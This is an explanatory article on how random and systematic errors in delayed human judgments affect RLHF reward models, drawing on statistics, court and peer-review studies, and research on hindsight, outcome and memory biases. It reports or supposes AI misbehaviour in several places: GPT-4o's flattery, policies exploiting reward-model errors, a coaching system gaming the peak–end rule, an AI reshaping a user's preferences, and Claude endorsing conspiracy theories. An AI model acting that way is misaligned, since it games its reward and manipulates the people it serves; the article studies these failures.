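# Random and systematic error in delayed human judgments used as training targets

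## Delayed judgments as training targets, and the two kinds of error

Developers train language models partly on human judgments of the models' answers. Most of these judgments are immediate, meaning that a person rates an answer right after reading it, before it has had any consequences. A delayed judgment, or hindsight judgment, is made after the person has seen some or all of the consequences. For example, someone who asked for career advice can say a year later whether it helped. Developers can use delayed judgments directly as a training target (the quantity the model is trained to increase), or they can train a second model to predict these judgments and use its predictions as the target.

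Delayed judgments still contain errors. A client may have been in a bad mood on the day of the survey, but such moods roughly cancel out across thousands of clients. Clients may also remember confident advice more fondly than it deserves, and surveying more clients does not remove this error. Statisticians call the first kind random error, or noise, and the second systematic error, or bias. The difference matters in training because a model can learn and reproduce a bias, while noise has no pattern to learn.

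### From ratings to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model on example conversations until it answers questions instead of just continuing text. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. The reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer, takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

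In RLHF, people typically compare two answers rather than rate each on a scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions change. The user preferred the second answer, but the record does not show whether the reason was the correct name, the caution or the length. A reward model can only separate these reasons using many comparisons, and if people like cautious-sounding answers for their own sake, it will learn that preference too.

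The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. To fit the reward model, developers choose the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so comparisons cannot determine their absolute level, as Liu and colleagues point out. If every rater is too generous to every answer by the same amount, the generosity therefore cancels out, but a bias that favours some answers over others distorts the scores.

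The reward model is only a stand-in for what people value, and a policy that chases its scores without restraint can drift towards answers that exploit its weaknesses. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. They maximise

average reward − τ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy in training and π₀ is the policy before this step. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: take the answers that π produces, compare how probable each is under π and under π₀, and average the logarithm of the ratio. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The number τ sets the price. For a fixed reward model the ideal solution is simple to write down: multiply each answer's old probability by exp(r/τ), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. A small τ means strong optimisation pressure, and small differences in reward then produce large differences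 in behaviour.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert describes it alongside a newer method in which a program checks the answer, as it can for arithmetic or code. No program can check whether somebody should have changed careers, so human judgment remains the obvious training target for such advice.

### Four kinds of judgment to train on

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *RLHS* that the usefulness of an answer often depends on what the user does next. An immediate rating is therefore partly a forecast of what will happen, and the answer itself can shape that forecast. In their example, a customer enjoys optimistic shopping advice and rates the conversation highly, then buys the product and regrets it. Training on the first rating rewards the model for giving optimistic advice.

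OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become too flattering. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily from then on. Its user feedback included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are nearly immediate judgments.

The second target is real hindsight, which requires waiting. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, while a control group talked about hobbies. Everyone answered surveys straight afterwards and again two to three weeks later. By then, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice. Yet they rated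 the advice no more helpful than the hobby group rated theirs, and their well-being was no better than the hobby group's.

The early and late measurements disagreed, but not in the direction the example of Liang's shopper would lead us to expect. Right after the conversation, the people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, and by the follow-up the gap had gone. A trainer who used mood on the day would have marked the advice down. Waiting can also make the result less favorable. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an AI that sought a relationship with its users made them feel better in the moment than one that avoided it (by about 2.5 percentage points), but the improvement faded over repeated sessions and brought no gain in psychosocial health.

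The verdict on research also comes late, because a flawed result can look convincing until someone tries to build on it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues worry about AI agents that do AI safety research, because much of that work consists of tasks with no clear criteria, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They expect the output to contain undetected systematic errors.

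Waiting to see an answer's real consequences is slow, and it is unethical when the advice is dangerous. One alternative is simulated hindsight, in which a model generates plausible consequences and the evaluator rates the answer after seeing them.

The fourth target is a predicted judgment, a model's estimate of what a person would say later or after more thought. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) proposed collecting a small number of slow judgments and many fast ones, and training a model to predict the slow from the fast. The method was meant for cases like a video lecture that seems useful at first but turns out, after hours of fact-checking, to be full of mistakes. The test used estimation puzzles and political statements. Participants gave a probability within 15 or 30 seconds and could then revise it over several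 minutes. They had more time to think but no consequences to look at, so the test covers only half of what hindsight offers. In the resulting 25,000 judgments, slow answers beat fast ones by less than the researchers had hoped, and the differences between participants were hard to distinguish from noise, which left the algorithms little to learn about individuals.

In practice these targets overlap. A policy produces far more answers during training than anyone could follow up for a year, so a developer with real hindsight ratings will usually fit a reward model to them and train the policy against that model. Training then optimizes the policy for predicted hindsight ratings, which contain the reward model's errors as well as the raters'.

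### Bias and random error in one formula

A judgment J splits into three parts:

J = T + b(x) + e

T is the true value, the thing that the judgment is meant to measure, such as how good a piece of advice was for the person who took it. The bias b(x) depends on x, the features of the question, the answer or the situation, and it returns whenever they do. The random error e averages zero, has nothing to do with x, and is independent from one judgment to the next. Write σ for its standard deviation. The error of a single judgment is b(x) + e, and when one squares this and takes the average, the cross term vanishes because e averages zero:

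mean squared error = b(x)² + σ²

That is bias squared plus variance. The root of this quantity, the root-mean-square error, is back in the units of the rating scale.

Suppose a financial adviser gives the same recommendation to many clients in similar circumstances, and a year later each client rates it on a ten-point scale. Each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. Clients also rate any confidently worded recommendation 0.5 points too high, regardless of its quality. One client's rating of such a recommendation has a root-mean-square error of √(0.25 + 1) = 1.12. Averaging the ratings of 25 independent clients divides the variance of the random error by 25, which reduces the root-mean-square error to √(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.54. Adding more clients can't reduce it below 0.5, because they all share the same bias.

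Adding more clients can even make the wrong ranking more likely, because averaging their ratings reduces random error but not bias. Suppose a plainly worded recommendation is worth 7.0 and a confidently worded one 6.8, but clients on average rate them 7.0 and 7.3. If the random errors are normally distributed, the worse recommendation gets the higher average rating 58% of the time with one rating of each, 86% with 25 ratings of each, and 98% with 100.

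Whether an error counts as bias or noise depends partly on which judges supply the ratings. Suppose a client dislikes jargon and always marks it down by a point. If a model is trained on this client's ratings alone, the error is systematic, and a hundred more ratings from the same person will not remove it. In a large and varied pool, other clients may like jargon as much as this one dislikes it, and if raters are assigned at random, this client's dislike becomes part of e. The number of different judges therefore matters more than the number of ratings. In the example, the bias toward confident wording remains because the whole pool shares it.

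Real data rarely show T and b(x) separately. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who had followed the chatbot's advice rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not, and the gap was just as wide in the hobby group. Following the advice may have done people good. But the researchers raise the possibility that those who followed it were readier to change in the first place, or more inclined to report what they thought the study expected. The extra point belongs to T if the advice helped, but largely to b(x) under the other two explanations, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which is right.

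### When raters err together

Averaging works as well as it does in the example only because the clients err independently. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of n ratings is

(σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

When ρ = 0, the variance of the average is σ²/n. When ρ is positive, the variance never falls below ρσ². Suppose the stock market did well that year and all the clients look back a little too kindly, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.2. Each client's error then has a common part with variance 0.2 and a private part with variance 0.8. Averaging over 25 clients reduces the private variance to 0.032 but leaves the common variance unchanged, for a total of 0.232. Adding the squared bias of 0.25 gives a root-mean-square error of √(0.25 + 0.232) = 0.69. The common part is better called shared error, since all the clients make it together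 and it is therefore not strictly random.

| Clients | Error if independent | Error if correlated at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 25 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.67 |

In large groups, even weak correlations between raters greatly reduce the information their judgments provide. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, where each group works under shared conditions. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the 1,000 raters give about as much information as 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is illustrative, because nobody has directly measured this correlation among the people who label data for RLHF.

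The same paper traces a bias through the whole pipeline, again with assumed numbers. Suppose stress makes raters favour a certain style of answer, raising the probability that they choose it by 15 percentage points in a fifth of the comparisons. Averaged over all comparisons, the increase is 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits this exactly gives the style an advantage of 0.12. Training then raises the odds of that style against its rival by 13% at τ = 1, and more than triples them at τ = 0.1. Whether real raters shift in this way is an open question, and the paper presents it as a hypothesis to test.

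The size of an error, then, is a poor guide to how much harm it will do in training. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reached a similar view from 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, where the structure of an error mattered more than its rate. They single out the exploitable error, a false positive (a bad answer that earns a reward) that the policy can learn to produce often enough for training to reinforce it. Confident wording seems likely to lead to such errors, since any language model can easily produce it. But their evidence comes mostly from programs and AI judges that check answers, and a rating that a client gives a year later involves more steps. A fallible person gives the rating after a delay in which memories and circumstances change, the rating is used to train a reward model, and a policy is then optimised to raise that model's score. At which of these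 steps does each kind of error shrink, persist or grow?

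## How reliable expert and judge ratings are

Researchers measure the reliability of ratings by showing the same case to several people and comparing their answers, or by showing it to one person twice. Most of the good measurements come from courts, scientific conferences and expert panels, and nearly all concern immediate judgments. People who already know the outcome can make further errors, such as hindsight bias, but there is no reason to think they avoid the errors found in immediate judgments.

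### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein split the disagreement among judges into three parts. Level noise is the difference between judges' averages: some judges are harsher than others across all cases. Stable pattern noise comes from lasting personal reactions to particular kinds of case, as when a generally harsh judge goes easy on young offenders. Occasion noise is variation within one judge, who may decide the same case differently on a bad day. If we measure each part as a standard deviation, the squares add up:

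total noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

All three parts average out across a large pool of independently chosen judges. Asking the same judge again reduces only the occasion noise.

| Source of error | Same judge, many ratings | Many judges, one rating each |
|---|---|---|
| Level noise | Stays | Averages out |
| Stable pattern noise | Stays | Averages out |
| Occasion noise | Averages out | Averages out |
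| Bias that all judges share | Stays | Stays |

Comparing two answers instead of scoring each one also removes level noise. Kahneman and colleagues measure noise as scatter around the judges' own average. The shared bias in the last row moves that average without adding scatter, so it is not noise by their definition.

### Courts

In 1974, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge sent identical case files to 50 federal judges in the northeastern United States and asked what sentence each would give. In an extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison with no fine to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. In a larger 1981 study, which *Noise* analyses, 208 federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical defendants. The judges agreed unanimously on whether to send the defendant to prison in only three cases. The average sentence was 7 years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by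 an average of 3.8 years on the same case.

Level noise in the 1981 study had a standard deviation of about 2.4 years, and pattern noise was just as large. Making every judge equally severe on average would have removed only half of this variance. Each judge saw each case once, so the pattern noise includes some occasion noise that the study could not separate.

Judges reading hypothetical files may behave differently from judges in a courtroom. Records of real decisions avoid this problem, but in them each judge sees different cases. Asylum courts allow a nearly fair comparison, because a case's merits generally have little to do with which judge receives it. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, analysed about 140,000 decisions by US immigration judges. One judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, and another in the same building granted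 it to 88%. This pair is an extreme example, but differences between their cases could hardly explain so large a gap.

Occasion noise is harder to measure from court records, as the dispute over "hungry judges" shows. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole, by eight Israeli judges. Prisoners won about 65% of cases heard right after a food break. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and recovered after the next break. The paper became a standard example of tiredness or hunger affecting judges' decisions.

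Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same year that the order of the cases was not random. The boards tried to finish with one prison before each break, and they usually heard prisoners without a lawyer last, who won much less often. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline remained when they controlled for legal representation. Andreas Glöckner pointed out in 2016 that favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will produce some of the decline without being any harsher. His simulations suggested that the original paper had overestimated the effect.

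I would not use the parole study as an estimate of occasion noise. In *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found a far smaller effect of case order in US asylum courts, where judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had approved the previous one.

### Conference reviews and later citations

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested its own reviewing. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, gave 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about acceptance on 43 of them (26%). In 2021 Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 882 submissions, and the committees disagreed on 203 (23%). The conference accepts about a quarter of submissions, so two committees choosing at random would disagree on about 37.5%. The real committees disagreed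 less often, but in both years roughly half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had used new reviewers.

Cortes and Lawrence later compared the 2014 scores with the citations the papers had collected by 2021, a rare test of early judgments against a later measure. They found no correlation between score and citations among accepted papers, but some among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

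Citations are an imperfect measure of quality because papers on fashionable topics or by famous authors also tend to be cited more. Looking only at accepted papers also removes much of the variation in scores, which weakens any correlation. Still, the result gives little reason to trust fine distinctions near the top of the scale. This matters for training because a policy often has to choose between answers that all look good.

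### Agreement is not accuracy

How much could noise alone weaken the link between scores and the truth? Let R be the reliability of a rating, meaning the correlation between two independent judges' ratings of the same items. Let S be the part of the rating that the judges have in common, which is the true value T plus any bias they share. The rest is noise and has nothing to do with T, so

correlation(J, T) = √R × correlation(S, T)

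The last factor is at most 1, so the correlation with the truth cannot exceed √R. A reliability of 0.25 limits the correlation to 0.5, and a reliability of 0.5 limits it to 0.71. Averaging n judges raises the reliability to nR / [1 + (n − 1)R], which also raises the limit.

Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective, which corresponds to a reliability of about 0.5. The average of three reviews would then have a reliability of 0.75, and its correlation with citations could be at most 0.87. Disagreement between reviewers therefore cannot by itself explain why scores did not correlate with citations among accepted papers. Other possible causes are the narrow range of those papers' scores, the flaws of citations as a measure of quality, and biases that reviewers share.

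Reliability sets only an upper limit on how well ratings can correlate with quality. Suppose every client judges financial advice only by how confident it sounds. Their ratings agree perfectly, so R = 1, but they correlate with the quality of the advice only as strongly as confidence does. High reliability therefore doesn't show that individual ratings are good, although low reliability does show that they are poor.

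### Expert labels for AI

Experts agree even less when they judge research that nobody has carried out yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues then checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

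Before discussion, agreement was 53%, barely better than a coin flip. Discussion did not help overall, as agreement afterwards was 49%. But among judgments that researchers made with "strong" confidence after discussion, agreement with the other pair was 68%, and it rose to 83% when the two scores also differed by at least two points (on only about 18 pairs of proposals). The final benchmark applies both filters to a wider set of comparisons and contains 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%. Because that estimate covers only the clearest cases, 53% is a better guide to agreement on an arbitrary pair of proposals.

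If the researchers' errors are independent, each researcher is right more often than these percentages suggest. Two people who are each right with probability a agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², because they can be right together or wrong together. Agreement of 53% then implies that each is right 62% of the time, and agreement of 68% implies 80%. The calculation fails if they share errors, because two people who are each right only half the time can also agree on 68% of pairs. The benchmark can't show whether the errors are independent, because it compares researchers with each other and not with how the projects turned out.

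Recordings of the discussions suggest what kind of noise this was. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which is closest to occasion noise and can be fixed by a second reading. Another 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. Those look more like stable pattern noise, which would persist if the same researchers read the proposals again.

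The researchers may also have had too little time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that they had about 10 minutes to read and discuss each proposal, which the commenter thought was too short to form a considered opinion. The published schedule supports this estimate, with 150 minutes for 15 proposals. More time might help the researchers agree, but it would do less to reduce disagreements that come from differences in what they value.

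AI models did worse at predicting the experts' choices, which a developer would need them to do in order to train on predicted judgments. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, at the edge of what random guessing could plausibly produce on 92 pairs. None of the other leading models did clearly better than chance. Some of the errors were systematic. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

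Experts can agree more closely on a narrower task. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) contains expert ratings of critiques of arguments. On the 209 critiques that Cooper and Oesterheld both rated, Oesterheld's ratings had an average loss of 0.139 against Cooper's first ratings, where zero would be a perfect match. On a subset that a larger group rated, each rater's final ratings differed from the group average by only 0.044 to 0.065 on the dataset's own measure. These numbers are smaller partly because the group average includes the rater's own score. The raters also worked blind only at first, and ratings revised after seeing or discussing other people's are no longer independent evidence. The best AI models were beginning to approach expert performance on this dataset, so the poor results on research proposals do not extend to every kind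 of expert judgment.

### Judges who make the same mistakes

AI judges make it easier to measure shared errors, because researchers can give thousands of items to the same panel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers. In the main task, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer is the majority vote of 100 people.

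For each pair of models, Kohli measured the correlation between their errors, which averaged 0.39. The effective number of judges follows from the formula for correlated raters in the previous section:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

So the nine judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the equivalent number of independent judges above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The pattern held on two related language tasks and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers.

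| Task | Effective judges (of 9) | Majority vote | Best single judge | Majority vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Even unanimous panels were wrong on 9% of items in the main task, compared with about 0.02% if the judges' errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. Giving the more accurate judges more weight barely helped, because their votes contained too little independent information.

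Kohli estimates that panels of people on the three language tasks contain 4.0 to 5.8 effective judges, about twice as many as the AI panels. But this comparison cannot detect errors that people share, because it uses the majority vote of the same pool of people as the correct answer. If most of them make the same mistake, it counts as correct.

Judges from different companies still tend to make the same errors. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), errors on RewardBench had a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one (a model that anyone can download). Mixing strong and weak judges therefore makes their errors more independent, but the weaker judges also make more errors. The experiment does not show why strong models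 err together. Part of the reason could be mistakes in the benchmark's answer key, which would make every good judge appear wrong on the same questions.

The people who label training data may share errors too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's "rater state bias" hypothesis, which is untested, holds that stressful working conditions change what raters prefer. Changes in different directions would average out. But if stress usually shifts people towards the same kind of answer, such as an emotionally validating one, averaging would not remove the shift, even if each rater were stressed for separate reasons.

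The strain could come from distressing material in the comparison task, or it could carry over from other jobs, such as labelling harmful content. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, and there is much less about people who compare AI answers. Comparing raters with one another would not reveal the bias, because they would all have shifted together. Testing whether strain biases ratings requires records of workload, breaks and earlier assignments, which public preference datasets usually lack.

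## What waiting removes from a judgment and what it adds

An immediate rating of career advice contains the error in the client's forecast of how the new job will go. Part of this error is random and part is systematic, as with the optimistic shopping advice in Liang and colleagues' example.

Waiting removes both the random and the systematic parts of forecasting error, but only once the consequences have arrived. A client who rates a pension plan after one year still has to forecast the next thirty.

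Delay also adds errors. The client now knows the result, which depended partly on luck, and has to remember what the adviser said and how the year felt. The advice may also have changed what the client wants.

### Hindsight bias

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975) measured this hindsight bias. Israeli students read a short description of an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave a probability for each of four possible endings. One group read only the description. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence that presented a different ending as the real one, so three of these groups read a false ending.

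In all 24 comparisons, students gave an ending a higher average probability when they believed it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have done without knowing the ending, and the increase was still 9.2 points.

Students' beliefs about who had won also changed which facts they considered important. Those who believed the British had won thought it mattered that British officers had learned caution from their defeats, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought it mattered much less. A client whose new employer has gone bankrupt may likewise find the warning signs obvious and blame the adviser for missing them.

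*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.39, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within a group. If the answers are normally distributed, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who do not. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) reported a correlation of 0.17 across 122 studies, equivalent to a d of about 0.35. Both reviews found that quiz questions about facts can produce unusually large effects, so the bias in ratings of advice may be smaller than these averages.

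FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) replicated the effect with 890 participants and found d = 0.60. In one of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), 431 Brazilians showed no significant difference, although pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. That study and the other failure, by Pinto in 2024, both examined depressive symptoms and reported their results in nearly the same words, so they may describe the same data. The effect is probably real, but Fischhoff's 10.8 points should not be used as a general estimate of its size.

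In court, hindsight can make a reasonable decision look negligent. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked participants to judge a city's precautions against a flood. About three quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost of further precautions. Most of those who judged the same choice after a flood, acting as jurors, found the city negligent. A procedure meant to counter the bias made no significant difference.

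Some of this change in judgment is legitimate learning. Fischhoff acknowledged that someone who hears of an unexpected Gurkha victory has reason to think such victories are more common than they had believed. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Groß and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which hindsight bias appeared together with better estimates for new items. The rater's mistake is to assume that the adviser could have known what became common knowledge only later.

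This error is systematic because each client blames the adviser for missing whatever went wrong in their own case. An adviser who commits to one forecast will therefore often look careless, while one who lists every conceivable risk can always point to a warning. A policy trained on such ratings could learn to add warnings whether or not they help anyone decide.

### Outcome bias

Raters tend to judge a decision by its result even when they know the exact odds. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this outcome bias in 1988. Their first experiment had only 20 participants, who each rated 15 medical decisions, some of them identical except for the result. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people online, who each saw one decision with one result.

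The case concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Either the man or his physician decided to go ahead. Participants learned whether the operation had succeeded and rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

All participants knew the 8% risk, so the result of one operation was almost no evidence of whether the decision had been wise. Those who read of a success still rated the decision much higher than those who read of a failure, with d between 0.77 and 1.1. Among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the effect was 0.64, with wide uncertainty (0.21 to 1.08).

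The original experiment found smaller effects, from 0.21 to 0.53. Some participants remembered how they had rated the same decision with the other result and repeated that rating. The newer design is closer to a delayed rating of advice, because a client experiences only one result. But outcome bias does not appear in every setting. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* failed to confirm an earlier finding that chance results affect people's judgments of how ethical a decision was.

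### When luck becomes a bias

A policy will give similar advice to many people, so its developer wants to know how well that advice works on average for people in the same position. One client's result is this average plus luck. If raters respond equally to good and bad luck, the effects of luck on their ratings cancel across many clients, and outcome bias only makes each rating noisier. The bias becomes systematic when raters respond more strongly to good results than to bad ones, or the reverse.

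Suppose an adviser can recommend a safe investment that always gains £5,000 or a risky one that gains either £10,000 or nothing, with equal chances. Clients give one point for each £1,000 gained. The safe investment always gets 5 points, and the risky one gets 10 or 0, which also averages 5. The risky investment's ratings have a standard deviation of 5 points, but their average over 100 independent clients has a standard error of only half a point.

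Now suppose clients take off another 2 points when an investment visibly fails. The risky investment then gets 10 or −2, an average of 4. Clients with the safe investment see no failure, and they do not see the £10,000 they might have made. If they saw this missed gain and took off 2 points for it, the two averages would again be equal.

| How clients rate | Safe investment | Risky investment |
|---|---|---|
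| By the gain alone | 5 | 5 |
| 2 points off for a visible failure | 5 | 4 |
| 2 points off for a visible failure or a missed gain | 4 | 4 |

In the second row, the risky investment would have to be worth £6,000 on average to match the safe one. In general, the bias is −p × k, where p is the probability of a visible failure and k is the extra penalty. If k is the same for every failure, advice that often fails in small ways loses more points than advice that very rarely ends in disaster. A policy trained on these ratings would learn to avoid frequent, visible failures, even when risking them would serve clients better.

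People can read two answers but usually follow only one, so missed gains are hard to see. Delayed judgments therefore lack the direct comparison between answers that makes immediate preferences convenient. Without that comparison, differences in how harshly clients rate affect the data again. The calculation also assumes that each client's luck is independent, but if all 100 clients hold the same shares, luck introduces an error common to all their ratings.

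### Memory

Forgetting can add random error to a late rating, but memory also distorts experiences in predictable ways. In *When More Pain is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had people hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In a second trial, people did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly but remained unpleasant. Most people chose to repeat the longer trial, which contained more pain but ended less badly.

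The same paper describes a study in which viewers rated their feelings throughout short films, from penguins at play to an amputation. A weighted average of their ratings at the most intense moment and at the end predicted their later ratings well, a pattern psychologists call the peak–end rule. The length of the film had no separate effect.

The rule would favour some kinds of help over others. Suppose one eight-week coaching programme is worth 6 points every week, and another is worth 4 points a week for six weeks, then 9 and then 8, for an average of about 5.1. A client who remembers only the peak and the end, weighted equally, would rate the first programme 6 and the second 8.5. This error is systematic, and a coaching system could exploit it by saving its warmest encouragement for the last session.

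Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, confirmed in a meta-analysis that the peak–end effect is large and much stronger than the effect of duration. But the average over the whole experience predicted later ratings about as well as the peak and end did, so the coaching client is an extreme case. The peak–end rule also concerns experiences that people live through moment by moment, so we can infer little from it about whether a client correctly remembers that a mortgage was cheap.

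### When the advice changes the rater

In describing errors so far, we have assumed that the client wants the same things before and after the advice. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. It gives a person a separate reward function for each state of mind, which includes the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. An AI system's actions can move the person from one state to another, and the reward functions for the two states may assign opposite values to the same action.

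In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. The original Bob values each showing at −100. After the first one he becomes a conspiracy theorist, who values each showing at +100. Suppose that the AI shows him three, and that doing nothing is worth zero. The total depends on which Bob does the judging:

- By the original Bob's values, it is −300.
- If each showing counts as Bob sees it at the time, it is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.
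- By the final Bob's values, it is +300.

A delayed rating comes from Bob as he is at the end, when the AI may already have changed him. Carroll and colleagues write that training on this judgment gives the AI "carte blanche" to influence people, because the objections they had beforehand no longer count. Even one showing is then worthwhile for the AI, since it turns Bob into someone who approves of it.

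Using the original preferences instead also has problems. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the AI would work to keep him one, and would pull him back if he began to have doubts. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that followed his original preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

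We can't tell from the numbers which self is right, because the same arithmetic would describe good teaching if the conspiracy theories were replaced by piano lessons that a child dislikes at first and later loves. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards unwanted influence or is too cautious. One of the cautious objectives allows only policies that every possible version of the person would find at least as good as inaction, which in Bob's case leaves the AI with nothing to do.

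A change in the rater's preferences is hard to classify as bias or noise, because the true value depends on whether their earlier or later preferences define it. If the earlier preferences are the standard, the change is a systematic error, since particular kinds of answer cause it. An answer's influence on the rater is not always a reason to avoid late judgments. Clickbait, for example, satisfies a user at first but then lowers their trust, and only a later rating can reflect that loss.

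### Ratings before and after people act

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, offer some field evidence on how ratings change once people have acted. They studied more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. They used a classifier to identify conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their own value judgments, or lead them to act in ways that did not reflect their values. They also used it to look for signs that any of this had happened.

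| What the conversation could distort | Thumbs-up rate where the risk was present | Thumbs-up rate where it appeared to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

Regretted actions typically involved sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted. Some users wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Other users ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, but most of them kept these false beliefs and, like Bob, approved of what had changed them. Waiting may therefore correct a rating when people can recognise the harm, but not when the harm includes losing the ability to recognise it.

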